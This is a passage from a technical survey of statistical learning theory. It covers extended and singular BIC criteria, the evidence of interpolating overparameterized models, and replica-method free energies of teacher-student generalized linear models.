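Chen and Chen proved that the extended BIC is consistent for linear regression under this condition when the number of relevant covariates is fixed. In the example $\kappa=2$, so $\gamma$ must exceed 0.75. Ordinary BIC satisfies the condition only if $p$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

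Luo and Chen let the number of relevant covariates grow like $n^c$. The condition becomes $\gamma>(\kappa+c-\frac12)/(\kappa-c)$, provided the smallest true coefficients do not shrink too fast. With $\kappa=2$, the bound rises from 0.75 at $c=0$ to 1 at $c=\frac14$. They also prove consistency when $p$ grows like $\exp(n^a)$ with $0<a<1$, which is far larger than any limit on the size of a single model in the previous section.

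### Generalized linear models and Ising models

In logistic and Poisson regression, the extended BIC needs Laplace's formula to be accurate for every candidate at once. Foygel and Drton (2011), in *Bayesian Model Choice and Information Criteria in Sparse Generalized Linear Models*, prove that it is if every candidate has at most a fixed number of covariates. With high probability, the relative error in the evidence is at most a constant times

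$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(np)}n}$$

for all of these submodels simultaneously. For a thousand examples and a million covariates, this square root is 0.14. The error stays small because each integral is over only a few parameters, and the million covariates enter only through the logarithm. The theorem assumes that no small group of covariates is nearly collinear, that the true coefficients are bounded, and that the nonzero ones are much larger than $\sqrt{\log(np)/n}$.

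The extended BIC therefore differs from minus the log posterior probability of each submodel by at most a constant. Foygel and Drton prove that both the criterion and full Bayesian selection find the true set of covariates if $\gamma>1-1/(2\kappa)$.

They tested the criterion on spam detection, with 57 real features of emails and many fake features made by shuffling the real ones. At the largest size there were 600 emails and 1,368 features. A lasso, which penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients, generated 100 candidate models for each dataset. The selected models had the following average properties:

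| Selection method | Real features found | Fakes among selected features |
|:---|---:|---:|
| BIC | 33% | 20% |
| Extended BIC, $\gamma=0.25$ | 22% | 3% |
| Extended BIC, $\gamma=0.5$ | 17% | 0% |
| Cross-validation | 38% | 59% |

Here $\kappa$ is about 1.13, so the asymptotic condition would require $\gamma$ above 0.56. Smaller values of $\gamma$ already removed most of the fake features but also missed more real ones. Cross-validation did worst at excluding fake features, but it is designed for accurate prediction, which a few weak irrelevant features may not harm much.

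Barber and Drton (2014), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection with Bayesian information criteria*, extend the method to networks of binary variables. In an Ising model, each variable's distribution given all the others is a logistic regression on its neighbors in a graph. One can therefore recover the graph with $p$ regressions, one per variable. There are now about $p^2$ chances to include a false neighbor, so the condition becomes $\gamma>2-1/(2\kappa)$. If each variable has at most $k$ neighbors, the required sample size is a constant times $k^3\log p$. The neighborhoods can grow with $n$, but more slowly than $n^{1/3}$.

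Gohain and Jansson point out that the extended BIC is inconsistent when $n$ is fixed and the noise variance goes to zero, because the chance that it selects an irrelevant covariate does not depend on the noise level. Like BIC, it omits the determinant of the Fisher information, which grows as the noise shrinks. Their robust version restores the dependence on noise through the ratio of the data's total variance to the residual variance, which makes the penalty larger when the noise is small.

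### The singular BIC

In singular models, BIC's coefficient of $\log n$ is itself wrong, and neither a prior over models nor restoring the missing determinant corrects it. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, show this with a mixture of two Gaussians of known variance, which has three parameters. They simulated datasets of 50 to 100 points and estimated the evidence by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior. When the data came from two well-separated components, the complexity penalty rose with $\log n$ at a slope of 1.49, close to BIC's 1.5. When the data came from a single Gaussian, the slope was 0.81, close to the learning coefficient of 0.75.

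Using $\lambda$ in place of $p/2$ is circular, because $\lambda$ depends on the unknown true distribution. In a regression with five responses and three covariates, a model that allows a coefficient matrix of rank up to 3 has $\lambda=7.5$ if the true rank is 3, but $\lambda=4.5$ and multiplicity 2 if the true rank is 0. At $n=1{,}000$, the penalty is 51.8 nats in the first case and 29.2 nats in the second, so choosing the right penalty requires already knowing the rank that one is trying to find.

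Drton and Plummer average over the possibilities. Let $\lambda_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of model $i$ when the truth lies in its submodel $j$ and in nothing smaller. The corresponding approximation to the evidence is

$$\hat Z_{ij}=e^{-nL_n(\hat w_i)}\,\frac{(\log n)^{m_{ij}-1}}{n^{\lambda_{ij}}}.$$

The approximate evidence of model $i$ is then an average over its submodels, including itself, weighted by their own approximate evidence:

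$$\hat Z_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\hat Z_{ij}\hat Z_j}{\sum_{j\le i}\hat Z_j}.$$

For the smallest model, $\hat Z_i$ is $\hat Z_{ii}$. For each larger model, the equation is quadratic in $\hat Z_i$ and has exactly one positive solution, so the equations can be solved in order, starting with the smallest model. The singular BIC is $\log \hat Z_i$. For smooth, positive priors, its penalty is never larger than BIC's. Drton and Plummer prove that, for a finite set of fixed models, the singular BIC selects the smallest true model and stays within a bounded distance of the log evidence.

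The singular BIC corrects the coefficient of $\log n$ but not the terms that matter when $p$ grows with $n$. In a regular model it equals BIC, so it fails on the group means in the same way.

In principal component analysis, the singular BIC improves on BIC, but only to a limited extent. Drton, McCormack and Windisch (2026), in *Asymptotics for Model Selection in Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, study a Gaussian model in which a few hidden components explain the correlations among $d$ measured variables. They calculate $\lambda$ for any number of components. A one-component model has $\lambda=(d+1)/2$ when there is one true component, and $(d+2)/4$ when there is none. They also show that the singular BIC finds the correct number of components for a wider range of signals than BIC does when $d$ and $n$ grow at a fixed ratio $d/n$ below 1.

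Let $t$ be the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix divided by the average of the others. When $d$ is large, going from zero components to one improves the fit by about $\frac n2(t-1-\log t)$. BIC selects the component if this improvement exceeds $\frac d2\log n$, and the singular BIC selects it at about half that value. With $d=500$ and $n=1{,}000$, $t$ must be above 6.3 for BIC and 4.2 for the singular BIC, while pure noise produces a value of about 2.9. If $d/n$ stays fixed, both thresholds rise with $\log n$, reaching 10.2 and 6.3 at $d=500{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$. Both criteria therefore miss a component of any fixed strength once $n$ and $d$ are large enough.

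## The evidence of models that fit their data exactly

The Bayes factors of the previous section apply only when $p<n$. With more parameters than data, a model can usually fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways, and its evidence depends on how much prior probability lies close to those fits. For regression, one can calculate this by working with the model's $n$ predictions instead of its $p$ parameters.

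### The surface of exact fits

Let $F(w)$ be the vector of a model's predictions on the $n$ training inputs, one number per example, and let $y$ be the vector of labels. Interpolation means solving $F(w)=y$, a system of $n$ equations in the $p$ parameters $w$. Each equation usually removes one dimension, so the solutions form a surface of dimension $p-n$. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves this for networks with smooth activation functions, after at most an arbitrarily small change to the labels. At a typical exact fit, the second-derivative matrix of the training loss has $n$ positive eigenvalues and $p-n$ zero eigenvalues.

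The surface of parameters that fit the data exactly could also be empty. Cooper constructs exact fits for certain smooth activations when the last hidden layer has at least $n$ units, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) conjectures that much narrower networks are enough.

For the two-weight network $abx$ with one training example, $x=1$ and label $c\ne0$, the weights that fit the data exactly form the hyperbola $ab=c$, which has dimension $2-1=1$. If the label is 0, they form two crossing lines instead, but any small change to the label turns the lines into a hyperbola.

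### Bayesian duality

Suppose the labels have Gaussian noise of variance $T$, which plays the role of a temperature. The evidence is

$$Z=\int\varphi(w)\,(2\pi T)^{-n/2}\,e^{-|F(w)-y|^2/2T}\,dw .$$

The likelihood depends on $w$ only through the predictions $z=F(w)$. Hodgkinson and colleagues therefore group together all parameters that make the same predictions. Let $DF$ be the $n\times p$ matrix of derivatives of the predictions, and let $J(w)=DF\,DF^\top$. The coarea formula, a change of variables for maps to a lower dimension, gives

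$$Z=\int_{\mathbb R^n}(2\pi T)^{-n/2}e^{-|z-y|^2/2T}\,\pi^*(z)\,dz,\qquad \pi^*(z)=\int_{F(w)=z}\frac{\varphi(w)}{\sqrt{\det J(w)}}\,dS(w),$$

where $dS$ is the $(p-n)$-dimensional area on the surface $F(w)=z$. The factor $\sqrt{\det J}$ is the rate at which the predictions change as $w$ moves off the surface. Hodgkinson and colleagues call this equality Bayesian duality. The dual model has $n$ parameters, namely the predictions themselves, and its prior $\pi^*$ is the density of the predictions of a network drawn from the original prior.

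As $T$ goes to zero, the Gaussian factor concentrates at $z=y$, and Laplace's method gives $Z\to\pi^*(y)$. In the two-weight example with standard Gaussian priors, $\pi^*$ is the density of a product of two independent normal variables. At the label $y=1$, this density is 0.134, so the free energy is 2.01 nats.

This step requires at least one exact fit and a finite integral of $\varphi/\sqrt{\det J}$. The predictions and the prior must be smooth, $DF$ must have full rank $n$ at every exact fit, and the evidence must stay finite as $T\to0$. The loss must have a minimum with positive curvature when each prediction equals its label, as squared error does.

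### The interpolating information criterion

For most networks $\pi^*(y)$ is still an integral over thousands of dimensions. Hodgkinson and colleagues apply Laplace's method a second time, now along the surface of exact fits. Write the prior as $\varphi\propto e^{-R/\tau}$, where $R$ is a regularizer and a smaller $\tau$ gives a sharper prior. Let $w_0$ be the minimizer of $R$ over all parameters and $w^*$ its minimizer among exact fits, both assumed unique. Then, for small $\tau$,

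$$F_n\approx\frac{R(w^*)-R(w_0)}{\tau}+\frac n2\log(2\pi\tau)+\frac12\log\det J(w^*)+\frac12\log\frac{\det\nabla^2_{\mathcal M}R(w^*)}{\det\nabla^2R(w_0)} .$$

Here $\nabla^2_{\mathcal M}R$ is the second-derivative matrix of $R$ along the surface, including the effect of the surface's curvature. It must have no zero eigenvalue at $w^*$.

In the two-weight example, $R=\frac12(a^2+b^2)$ has two minimizers on the hyperbola, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. With both included, the formula gives 1.92 nats at $\tau=1$, close to the exact 2.01. Larger networks have many symmetric copies of a minimizer, which contribute equally to the evidence.

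The right-hand side is smallest at $\tau=\frac2n[R(w^*)-R(w_0)]$. Substituting this value, multiplying by $2/n$ and dropping constants gives the interpolating information criterion:

$$\mathrm{IIC}=\log\big[R(w^*)-R(w_0)\big]+\frac1n\log\det J(w^*)+\frac1n\log\frac{\det\nabla^2_{\mathcal M}R(w^*)}{\det\nabla^2R(w_0)}-\log n .$$

A lower free energy is better. The first term measures how far the parameters must be from the prior's peak to fit the data. The second measures sharpness, since $J$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the second-derivative matrix of half the total squared error. The third compares the prior's curvature along the surface with its curvature at its peak. With several outputs per example, $n$ becomes the total number of labels.

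Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023) explain in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* that the order of the limits matters. Lowering $T$ first and then $\tau$ selects $w^*$, whereas lowering $\tau$ first makes the prior collapse onto $w_0$, whatever the data. Hodgkinson and colleagues also use the criterion to bound the average test loss of the posterior, with an added term for noise in the loss.

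### Minimum-norm regression

In linear regression with $R=\frac12|w|^2$, the surface of exact fits is flat, $w^*$ is the shortest weight vector that fits the data, and the curvature term vanishes. Both Laplace steps are then exact, and

$$\mathrm{IIC}=2\log|w^*|+\frac1n\log\det(XX^\top)-\log n .$$

Multiplying every feature by a constant changes the first two terms by equal and opposite amounts.

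As a test, let the features be independent standard Gaussians, the noise variance 1 and the squared length of the true weight vector 4. Only a few features matter, all models include them, and larger models add irrelevant ones. Random matrix theory gives the following values for large $n$:

| $p/n$ | Norm term | Sharpness minus $\log n$ | IIC | Excess test error | Same, tuned ridge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
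| 1.1 | 2.61 | −0.66 | 1.95 | 10.36 | 1.71 |
| 1.5 | 1.54 | −0.05 | 1.50 | 3.33 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.39 | 1.48 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| 10 | −0.67 | 2.25 | 1.58 | 3.71 | 3.69 |
| 100 | −2.99 | 4.60 | 1.61 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

With more features, a shorter weight vector fits the data, but the sharpness term rises. The criterion is lowest near $p=1.8n$, close to $p=2n$, where the test error of an exact fit is lowest. Differences in the criterion look small because it is calculated per example. At $n=1{,}000$, the log evidence is 61 nats higher for $p=2n$ than for $p=100n$.

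In the last column, ridge regression with the correct noise variance does best with the fewest features, and at $p=1.1n$ its excess error is a sixth of the exact fit's. The criterion compares exact fits only with each other, so it cannot show that fitting the noise was a mistake.

### The exponent of the empirical loss

A further consequence is a derivation from duality, not a theorem in Hodgkinson and colleagues' paper. Let $E(w)=\frac12|F(w)-y|^2$ be the training loss, summed over examples. Removing the Gaussian's normalizing factor from the evidence leaves

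$$\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-E(w)/T}\,dw=(2\pi T)^{n/2}\,\pi^*(y)\,\big[1+O(T)\big].$$

With the data fixed, this integral shrinks like $T^{n/2}$ as the temperature $T$ falls. The empirical loss therefore has its own exponent, $n/2$, which does not depend on $p$. Equivalently, the prior probability that $E(w)\le\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^{n/2}$, because the $n$ predictions must lie in a ball of radius $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ around the labels.

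The general rules in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) lead to the same exponent. Near a full-rank exact fit, the $n$ residuals can serve as $n$ of the $p$ coordinates. Each squared residual contributes one half to the exponent, and the other $p-n$ coordinates contribute nothing.

Lowering $T$ from 1 to $1/k$ has the same effect on $e^{-E/T}$ as counting every example $k$ times. In the ridge regression with 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, repeating the data eventually adds 500 nats to the complexity term for each unit of $\log k$. Collecting fresh examples eventually adds $\lambda=5{,}000$ nats per unit of $\log n$, because new examples constrain new directions. The slope for repeated data approaches 500 gradually, rising from 244 at the original noise level to 495 at a hundredth of that noise variance.

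The learning coefficient $\lambda$ comes from the population loss, which compares predictions at all possible inputs, so its zero-loss set can differ from that of the training loss. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, with unlimited data covering the whole input space, the exact fits of a two-layer network form a union of flat subspaces under a technical condition on the activation function.

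At a smooth point of the set of true parameters, $\lambda$ is at most half the number of constrained directions, and it can be smaller. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives an example with a three-parameter mixture of two binomial distributions. The true distribution constrains two directions, so the bound is 1, but the local value of $\lambda$ is $\frac34$ because the loss rises only as the fourth power of distance along one of them.

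The empirical exponent can also exceed $\lambda$. For example, $\lambda=17$ for the linear network from the first section with six inputs, six hidden units, six outputs and a true map of rank 3. Six noisy examples provide 36 labels, which the 72 weights can fit exactly. The empirical exponent is then 18. With more examples, an exact fit is impossible, but the exponent around the best fit is still 18 because noise gives the fitted map full rank.

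Watanabe's theorem still gives 17 because it keeps $T$ at 1. Noise shifts the three zero singular values of the true map by about $n^{-1/2}$. The posterior at that temperature has a width of about the same size, so it does not distinguish the shifted values from zero. Cooling the posterior on the same data makes it fit this noise as if it were real structure. Furman and Lau similarly note that the empirical loss fluctuates around the population loss in a geometrically complex way.

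### Rank-deficient Jacobians and classification

If the single label in the two-weight example is 0, $DF$ is zero at the origin. The density $\pi^*$ then has a logarithmic peak at 0, and the integral of $e^{-E/T}$ shrinks like $T^{1/2}\log(1/T)$. For the output $a^2bx$, which uses the first weight twice, the integral shrinks more slowly, like $T^{1/4}$. Two identical inputs with identical labels lower the exponent from $n/2$ to $(n-1)/2$, because the second copy adds no constraint. Lin shows that the smallest exponent at any point of the zero-loss set determines the overall exponent, which is therefore at most $n/2$ if any exact fit has full rank.

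In trained networks, $J$ can have full rank and still be nearly singular. Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (*Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, 2025) computed $\log\det J$ for several image classifiers, treating each class score as an output. The largest eigenvalue was more than $10^{12}$ times the smallest. For a MobileNet trained on 2,500 handwritten digits, the computed log-determinant per image was −81 in 64-bit arithmetic, −69 in 32-bit and −27 in 16-bit.

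As in ridge regression, an eigenvalue counts fully only when its contribution far exceeds the noise variance. With eigenvalues spread this widely, the exponent would reach $n/2$ only if the noise variance were more than twelve orders of magnitude below the largest contribution. At realistic noise levels, the effective degrees of freedom are a better guide to the exponent.

The computation is now practical. For a ResNet50 and 50,000 images, the matrix has 500,000 rows, and computing its exact log-determinant took almost nine days. Ameli and colleagues extrapolated it from a tenth of the images in 1.5 hours, with an error of 0.02%.

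Classification needs a different calculation because cross-entropy loss never reaches zero at finite weights. Classifying every example correctly imposes inequalities, which define a region of dimension $p$ instead of a surface of dimension $p-n$. If $E$ counts classification errors, then as $T \to 0$ the integral of $e^{-E/T}$ tends to the prior probability of making no errors, so its exponent is 0. Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest using the Brier score, a squared error on class probabilities, but it cannot reach zero with a softmax output either, because softmax probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) studies linear classification directly, with the number of examples and the input dimension growing at a fixed ratio. When that ratio is small enough, the posterior concentrates on weight vectors with a particular overlap with the true direction.

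### The choice of prior and the second Laplace step

BIC drops the prior, but here only the prior distinguishes between exact fits. Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that any exact fit minimizes some regularizer, such as the squared distance from that fit. With such a regularizer, $R(w^*)=R(w_0)$ and the criterion is minus infinity. Choosing the regularizer after seeing the solution therefore makes the comparison meaningless. For trained networks, they interpret $R$ as the combined effect of the architecture, optimizer and initialization, which is usually impossible to write down.

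The second Laplace step is also less reliable than its error of order $\tau$ suggests, because that order holds for fixed $n$ and $p$, and the constant can grow with the dimension of the surface. In the regression table at $p=10n$ and $n=1{,}000$, the optimal $\tau$ is about 0.0005. A draw from the prior restricted to the 9,000-dimensional surface then lies at a squared distance of about 4.6 from $w^*$, whose squared length is 0.51. This is past the concentration threshold. The formula is still exact in this case because the surface is flat and the prior is Gaussian. On a curved surface, the general error scale from the section on Gaussian approximations, $(p-n)^2\tau$, would be about 41,000 nats.

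Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, find a failure of this kind in linear regression with non-Gaussian priors, using $R=\sum_j|w_j|^q$. For $q>2$, their approximate free energy has a minimum over $\tau$ only if $p$ is below about $nq/(q-2)$, which is $3n$ for $q=3$. They conclude that the marginal likelihood approach itself fails for larger models.

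A scaling argument suggests instead that the approximation fails. Beyond the limit, the approximate free energy keeps falling as $\tau$ grows, but the formula applies only when $\tau$ is small. The exact free energy eventually rises like $\frac nq\log\tau$, because a wider prior gives any particular labels a lower density. It also rises as $\tau\to0$, so an optimal $\tau$ exists for every $p$.

Setting $q=1$ favors sparse weights, but Hu and Hodgkinson need a different derivation for this case because the regularizer has corners. In their experiments with $q=1$, the norm term and the sharpness term both fall as features are added, so there is no longer a tradeoff between them.

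They tested the criterion on eight datasets with random Fourier features (sines and cosines of random projections of the input). Its rank correlation with test error across model sizes was at least 0.99 on six of them and about 0.8 on a dataset of facial temperatures. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if test error falls with every added feature, the number of features alone would rank the models equally well. Their test with polynomial features is more informative, because test error did not keep falling as features were added and the criterion still tracked it.

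For deep networks with weak nonlinearities, *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (2024) obtains the same norm and log-determinant terms at zero temperature, plus corrections for finite width. For depth $\ell$ and width $H$, one correction adds $\ell\,(r-n)^2/4H$ to the log evidence, where $r$ is the squared length of $w^*$ divided by the prior variance. Setting $\tau$ to its optimal value in the linear model makes $r=n$, which removes this correction. It does not remove a second correction, which depends on the nonlinearity and on similarities between inputs.

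## Replica-method free energy of teacher-student models

An expansion around the best-fitting parameter fails when the number of examples $n$ and the number of parameters $p$ grow in proportion. But some averages over the parameters become almost deterministic as $p$ grows. Physicists had used such averages to calculate the free energy of materials with random interactions, and in 1989 Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida applied the method to learning from examples. They computed the free energy per parameter as $n$ and $p$ go to infinity with the ratio $\alpha=n/p$ held fixed.

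### The teacher and the student

In a teacher-student model, a random "teacher" generates the labels and a "student" of the same form learns from them. In the generalized linear model, the teacher has $p$ weights $w^0$, drawn independently from a distribution $P_0$ with mean square $\rho$. Each input $x$ has $p$ independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The label $y$ depends on the input only through

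$$z=\frac{x\cdot w^0}{\sqrt p},\qquad y\sim P(y\mid z).$$

The choice of $P(y\mid z)$ determines the model. Adding Gaussian noise to $z$ gives linear regression, a logistic probability gives logistic regression, and the sign of $z$ gives the perceptron, a single-layer classifier. The student is Bayes-optimal, with prior $P_0$ and likelihood $P(y\mid z)$.

### The replica method

The aim is the average of $\log Z_n$ over random datasets. Averaging $Z_n$ itself would be easier, but a few rare datasets with a very large $Z_n$ can dominate that average. The replica method uses the identity

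$$\mathbb E[\log Z_n]=\lim_{k\to0}\frac1k\log\mathbb E\big[Z_n^k\big].$$

When $k$ is a whole number, $Z_n^k$ is the evidence of $k$ copies of the student, called replicas, that all see the same data. The teacher generated the labels with the same likelihood, so it enters as one more copy, with index 0:

$$\mathbb E\big[Z_n^k\big]=\int\prod_{a=0}^k dP_0(w^a)\,\Big[\mathbb E_x\int dy\prod_{a=0}^k P\big(y\mid x\cdot w^a/\sqrt p\big)\Big]^n .$$

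The next step is to average over the inputs. For fixed weights, the $k+1$ numbers $x\cdot w^a/\sqrt p$ are sums of many small independent terms, so they are jointly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Their covariances are the overlaps

$$Q_{ab}=\frac{w^a\cdot w^b}{p}.$$

As Lauditi, Troiani and Mézard (2023), in *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning*, point out, the copies were independent for a given dataset, but averaging over the data couples them. The quantity in square brackets now depends only on $Q$; call it $B(Q)$. Let $e^{pS(Q)}$ be the prior probability that $k+1$ independent draws have overlaps $Q$, up to factors that do not grow exponentially. An integral over $(k+1)p$ weights then becomes an integral over a small matrix,

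$$\mathbb E\big[Z_n^k\big]\approx\int dQ\;e^{\,p\,[S(Q)+\alpha\log B(Q)]} .$$

For large $p$, a stationary point of the exponent, called the saddle point, dominates the integral. This is Laplace's method again, but the number of variables no longer grows with $p$.

Taking $k$ to zero requires a saddle-point formula that is defined when $k$ is not a whole number. The replica-symmetric assumption provides one by treating all student copies as interchangeable, so that every pair has the same overlap $q$. For a Bayes-optimal student, the teacher is statistically equivalent to another draw from the posterior, so the overlap between student and teacher is also $q$, and the overlap of each copy with itself is $\rho$. These averaged quantities are the order parameters. Only $q$ and a companion variable $r$, which comes from calculating $S(Q)$, remain unknown.

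Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) give the full derivation in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* and note that two of its steps lack justification. The derivation extends a formula for whole numbers $k$ to values near zero, and it takes $p$ to infinity before taking $k$ to zero, although the definition requires the opposite order. Researchers still use the same steps for new models, including an attention layer in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025).

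### The Bayes-optimal formula

The result is

$$-\frac{F_n}{p}\;\longrightarrow\;\sup_{0\le q\le\rho}\;\inf_{r\ge0}\;\Big\{\psi(r)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac{rq}2\Big\}.$$

Both functions describe problems with a single unknown number. In the first problem, the student observes one weight $w^*$ from $P_0$ through the noisy signal $\sqrt r\,w^*+\xi$, with $\xi$ standard normal:

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb E\log\int dP_0(w)\,e^{\,r w w^*+\sqrt r\,w\xi-rw^2/2}.$$

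In the second, $z=\sqrt q\,V+\sqrt{\rho-q}\,W$ with $V$ and $W$ standard normal. The student knows $V$ but not $W$, and $\Psi(q)$ is the average log probability that it gives to the label:

$$\Psi(q)=\mathbb E\log\int P\big(y\mid\sqrt q\,V+\sqrt{\rho-q}\,u\big)\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,du .$$

The maximizer $q^*$ also determines how well the student generalizes. The mean squared error of the posterior mean is $\rho-q^*$ per weight, unless the labels leave the overall sign of the weights undetermined. For the perceptron, the probability of misclassifying a new input is $\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{q^*/\rho}$.

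The log loss follows from the chain rule for the evidence. One more example raises $\alpha$ by $1/p$ and the free energy by $-\Psi(q^*)$, because $q$ and $r$ are already at a stationary point. The expected log loss on the next label is therefore $-\Psi(q^*)$, while the teacher's own loss is $-\Psi(\rho)$. The complexity term is again the average of $F_n-nL_n(w^0)$, and its slope against $\log n$ at fixed $p$ is

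$$\lambda(n)=n\,\big[\Psi(\rho)-\Psi(q^*)\big],$$

which is $n$ times the excess log loss of the posterior's prediction.

### Proof by adaptive interpolation

*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved the formula without the replica method. The theorem requires independent input entries with mean 0, variance 1 and bounded third moments, and a prior with a finite third moment. The labels must either include some Gaussian noise or take values in a discrete set, and the function that produces them must be continuous almost everywhere and satisfy a moment bound. The results for $q^*$ and the generalization error hold whenever the maximizer is unique, which is true for almost every $\alpha$.

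The proof uses the adaptive interpolation method, which Barbier and Macris (2017) developed in *The adaptive interpolation method* from earlier work on magnetic materials by Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli. It connects the real problem, at time $t=0$, to a solvable one at $t=1$. As $t$ increases, independent scalar variables gradually replace the weights' contribution to the labels. The student also receives a separate noisy observation of each weight, which becomes clearer as $t$ increases. At $t=1$ the problem has split into the two single-number problems in the formula.

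The derivative of the free energy along this path is a simple term plus a remainder. The remainder contains the difference between $q(t)$, a function that sets the path, and the overlap between a posterior draw and the teacher. Guerra and Toninelli's method fixes the path in advance, whereas Barbier and Macris choose $q(t)$ to equal the average overlap at time $t$. The remainder then vanishes if the overlap hardly fluctuates. In a Bayes-optimal model, a tiny amount of extra information about the weights suppresses these fluctuations without changing the limiting free energy. For the generalized linear model, Barbier and colleagues then choose the second path function, $r(t)$, in two ways. A constant $r(t)$ gives a lower bound on the average of $\log Z_n$ per parameter, and one that adapts to the overlap gives a matching upper bound.

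### Agreement with ridge regression

For a linear output with noise variance 1 and Gaussian weights of variance $s$, both functions are explicit:

$$\psi(r)=\tfrac12\big[rs-\log(1+rs)\big],\qquad \Psi(q)=-\tfrac12\log\big[2\pi e\,(1+s-q)\big].$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $r=\alpha/(1+s-q)$ and $s-q=s/(1+rs)$. With $v=s-q$, the posterior variance of the signal at a fresh input, these combine into

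$$v=s\Big(1-\alpha\frac v{1+v}\Big).$$

The Marchenko–Pastur law gave this same equation for ridge regression. Substituting it back reproduces the earlier complexity term exactly, including the 340 nats for 10,000 features and 1,000 examples. The overlap formula therefore includes the random-matrix result as a special case, but it also applies to outputs for which the evidence is not a determinant. *A renormalization-group inspired lattice-based framework for piecewise generalized linear models* (2026) makes a similar check of generalization error by recovering a 1992 result of Krogh and Hertz in which effective degrees of freedom measure complexity.

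### When p/2 returns at large α

Suppose that $P_0$ has a smooth density and that each label carries a finite amount of Fisher information about $z$, with average $\mathcal I$. For linear regression with unit noise, $\mathcal I=1$. As $\alpha$ grows, $q^*$ approaches $\rho$, $r$ approaches $\alpha\mathcal I$, and the error per weight falls like $1/r$. Expanding the formula gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E[F_n-nL_n(w^0)]}{p}\approx\frac12\log\alpha+\frac12\log\frac{\mathcal I}{2\pi e}+h(P_0),$$

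where $h(P_0)=-\int P_0\log P_0$ is the entropy of the prior. Multiplying by $p$ turns the first term into $\frac p2\log n-\frac p2\log p$. The coefficient of $\log n$ is therefore $p/2$, the learning coefficient of this regular model. The other terms match the average of Laplace's formula.

As in the quadratic toy model, the slope approaches its limit well before the total does. In linear regression with $s=1$ and $\alpha=10$, $\lambda(n)$ is already 94% of $p/2$.

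The assumption of finite Fisher information fails in the noiseless perceptron, where $\mathcal I$ is infinite because a tiny change in the weights can make an observed label impossible. With Gaussian weights, the complexity term then grows like $p\log\alpha$, and $\lambda(n)$ tends to $p$ instead of $p/2$. This is because the chance of misclassifying an input is proportional to the angle between student and teacher, whereas the excess loss of a regular model is proportional to the squared distance. Aubin and colleagues report that the Bayes-optimal error falls like $1/\alpha$, and solving the equations for large $\alpha$ gives an error of about $0.44/\alpha$. Watanabe's theorem does not cover this model because its log-likelihood ratio is not analytic.

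The slope also depends on the prior. If each weight is exactly zero with probability $1-c$ and Gaussian otherwise, the slope is $cp/2$ when the Fisher information is finite. With enough data, the student can identify the zeros, so only the nonzero weights contribute to the logarithm.

### Binary weights

If each weight is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the free energy has no $\log n$ term. The teacher has prior probability $2^{-p}$, so $Z_n$ is at least $2^{-p}e^{-nL_n(w^0)}$ and the complexity term is at most $p\log2$. In the volume law, the prior probability of nearly optimal weights stops shrinking once it reaches the probability of the teacher, so the exponent $\lambda$ is zero. The whole complexity penalty is in the constant term, which is 6,931 nats for 10,000 weights.

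In the noiseless perceptron, the approach to that constant ends with a jump, which Barbier and colleagues place at $\alpha\approx1.249$. Solving the formula numerically gives 1.245, and *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports the same value. Below this threshold, exponentially many binary weight vectors classify every training example correctly, typically about $10^{46}$ for $p=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=1$. Above it, typically only the teacher remains. At the threshold, the overlap $q^*$ jumps from 0.69 to 1, and the probability of misclassifying a fresh input drops from about 19% to zero.

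The jump comes from a competition between the number of weight vectors at a given overlap with the teacher and the chance that each one fits the data. There are about $e^{pS(R)}$ binary vectors with overlap $R$, where $S(R)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $(1+R)/2$. Each fits all $n$ labels with probability $(1-\frac1\pi\arccos R)^n$. The expected number that fit is therefore about

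$$\exp\Big\{p\Big[S(R)+\alpha\log\Big(1-\frac{\arccos R}\pi\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

For small $\alpha$ the exponent is positive at intermediate overlaps. Once it is negative for every $R$ below 1, only the teacher is left. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes a similar competition between classification error and entropy when training is very noisy. The simple count averages $Z_n$, which gives too much weight to rare datasets and puts the threshold at $\alpha = 1.448$. The replica method corrects this to 1.245.

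The examples rule out even the teacher's nearest neighbors. Flipping one of 10,000 weights changes the label of a random input with probability 0.0064, so it causes about 64 errors on average over 10,000 examples. With Gaussian weights, the teacher has no nearest neighbor, because there are always vectors even closer to it. The prior volume of these vectors shrinks gradually to zero as $R$ approaches 1, which produces the logarithm.

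The following table gives the complexity term divided by $p$, with $\lambda(n)/p$ in parentheses, from a numerical solution of the formula. The weights have mean square 1, and the linear model has noise variance 1.

| $\alpha$ | Linear output, Gaussian weights | Sign output, Gaussian weights | Sign output, binary weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.29 (0.24) | 0.60 (0.51) | 0.59 (0.47) |
| 1.2 | 0.34 (0.27) | 0.69 (0.57) | 0.68 (0.49) |
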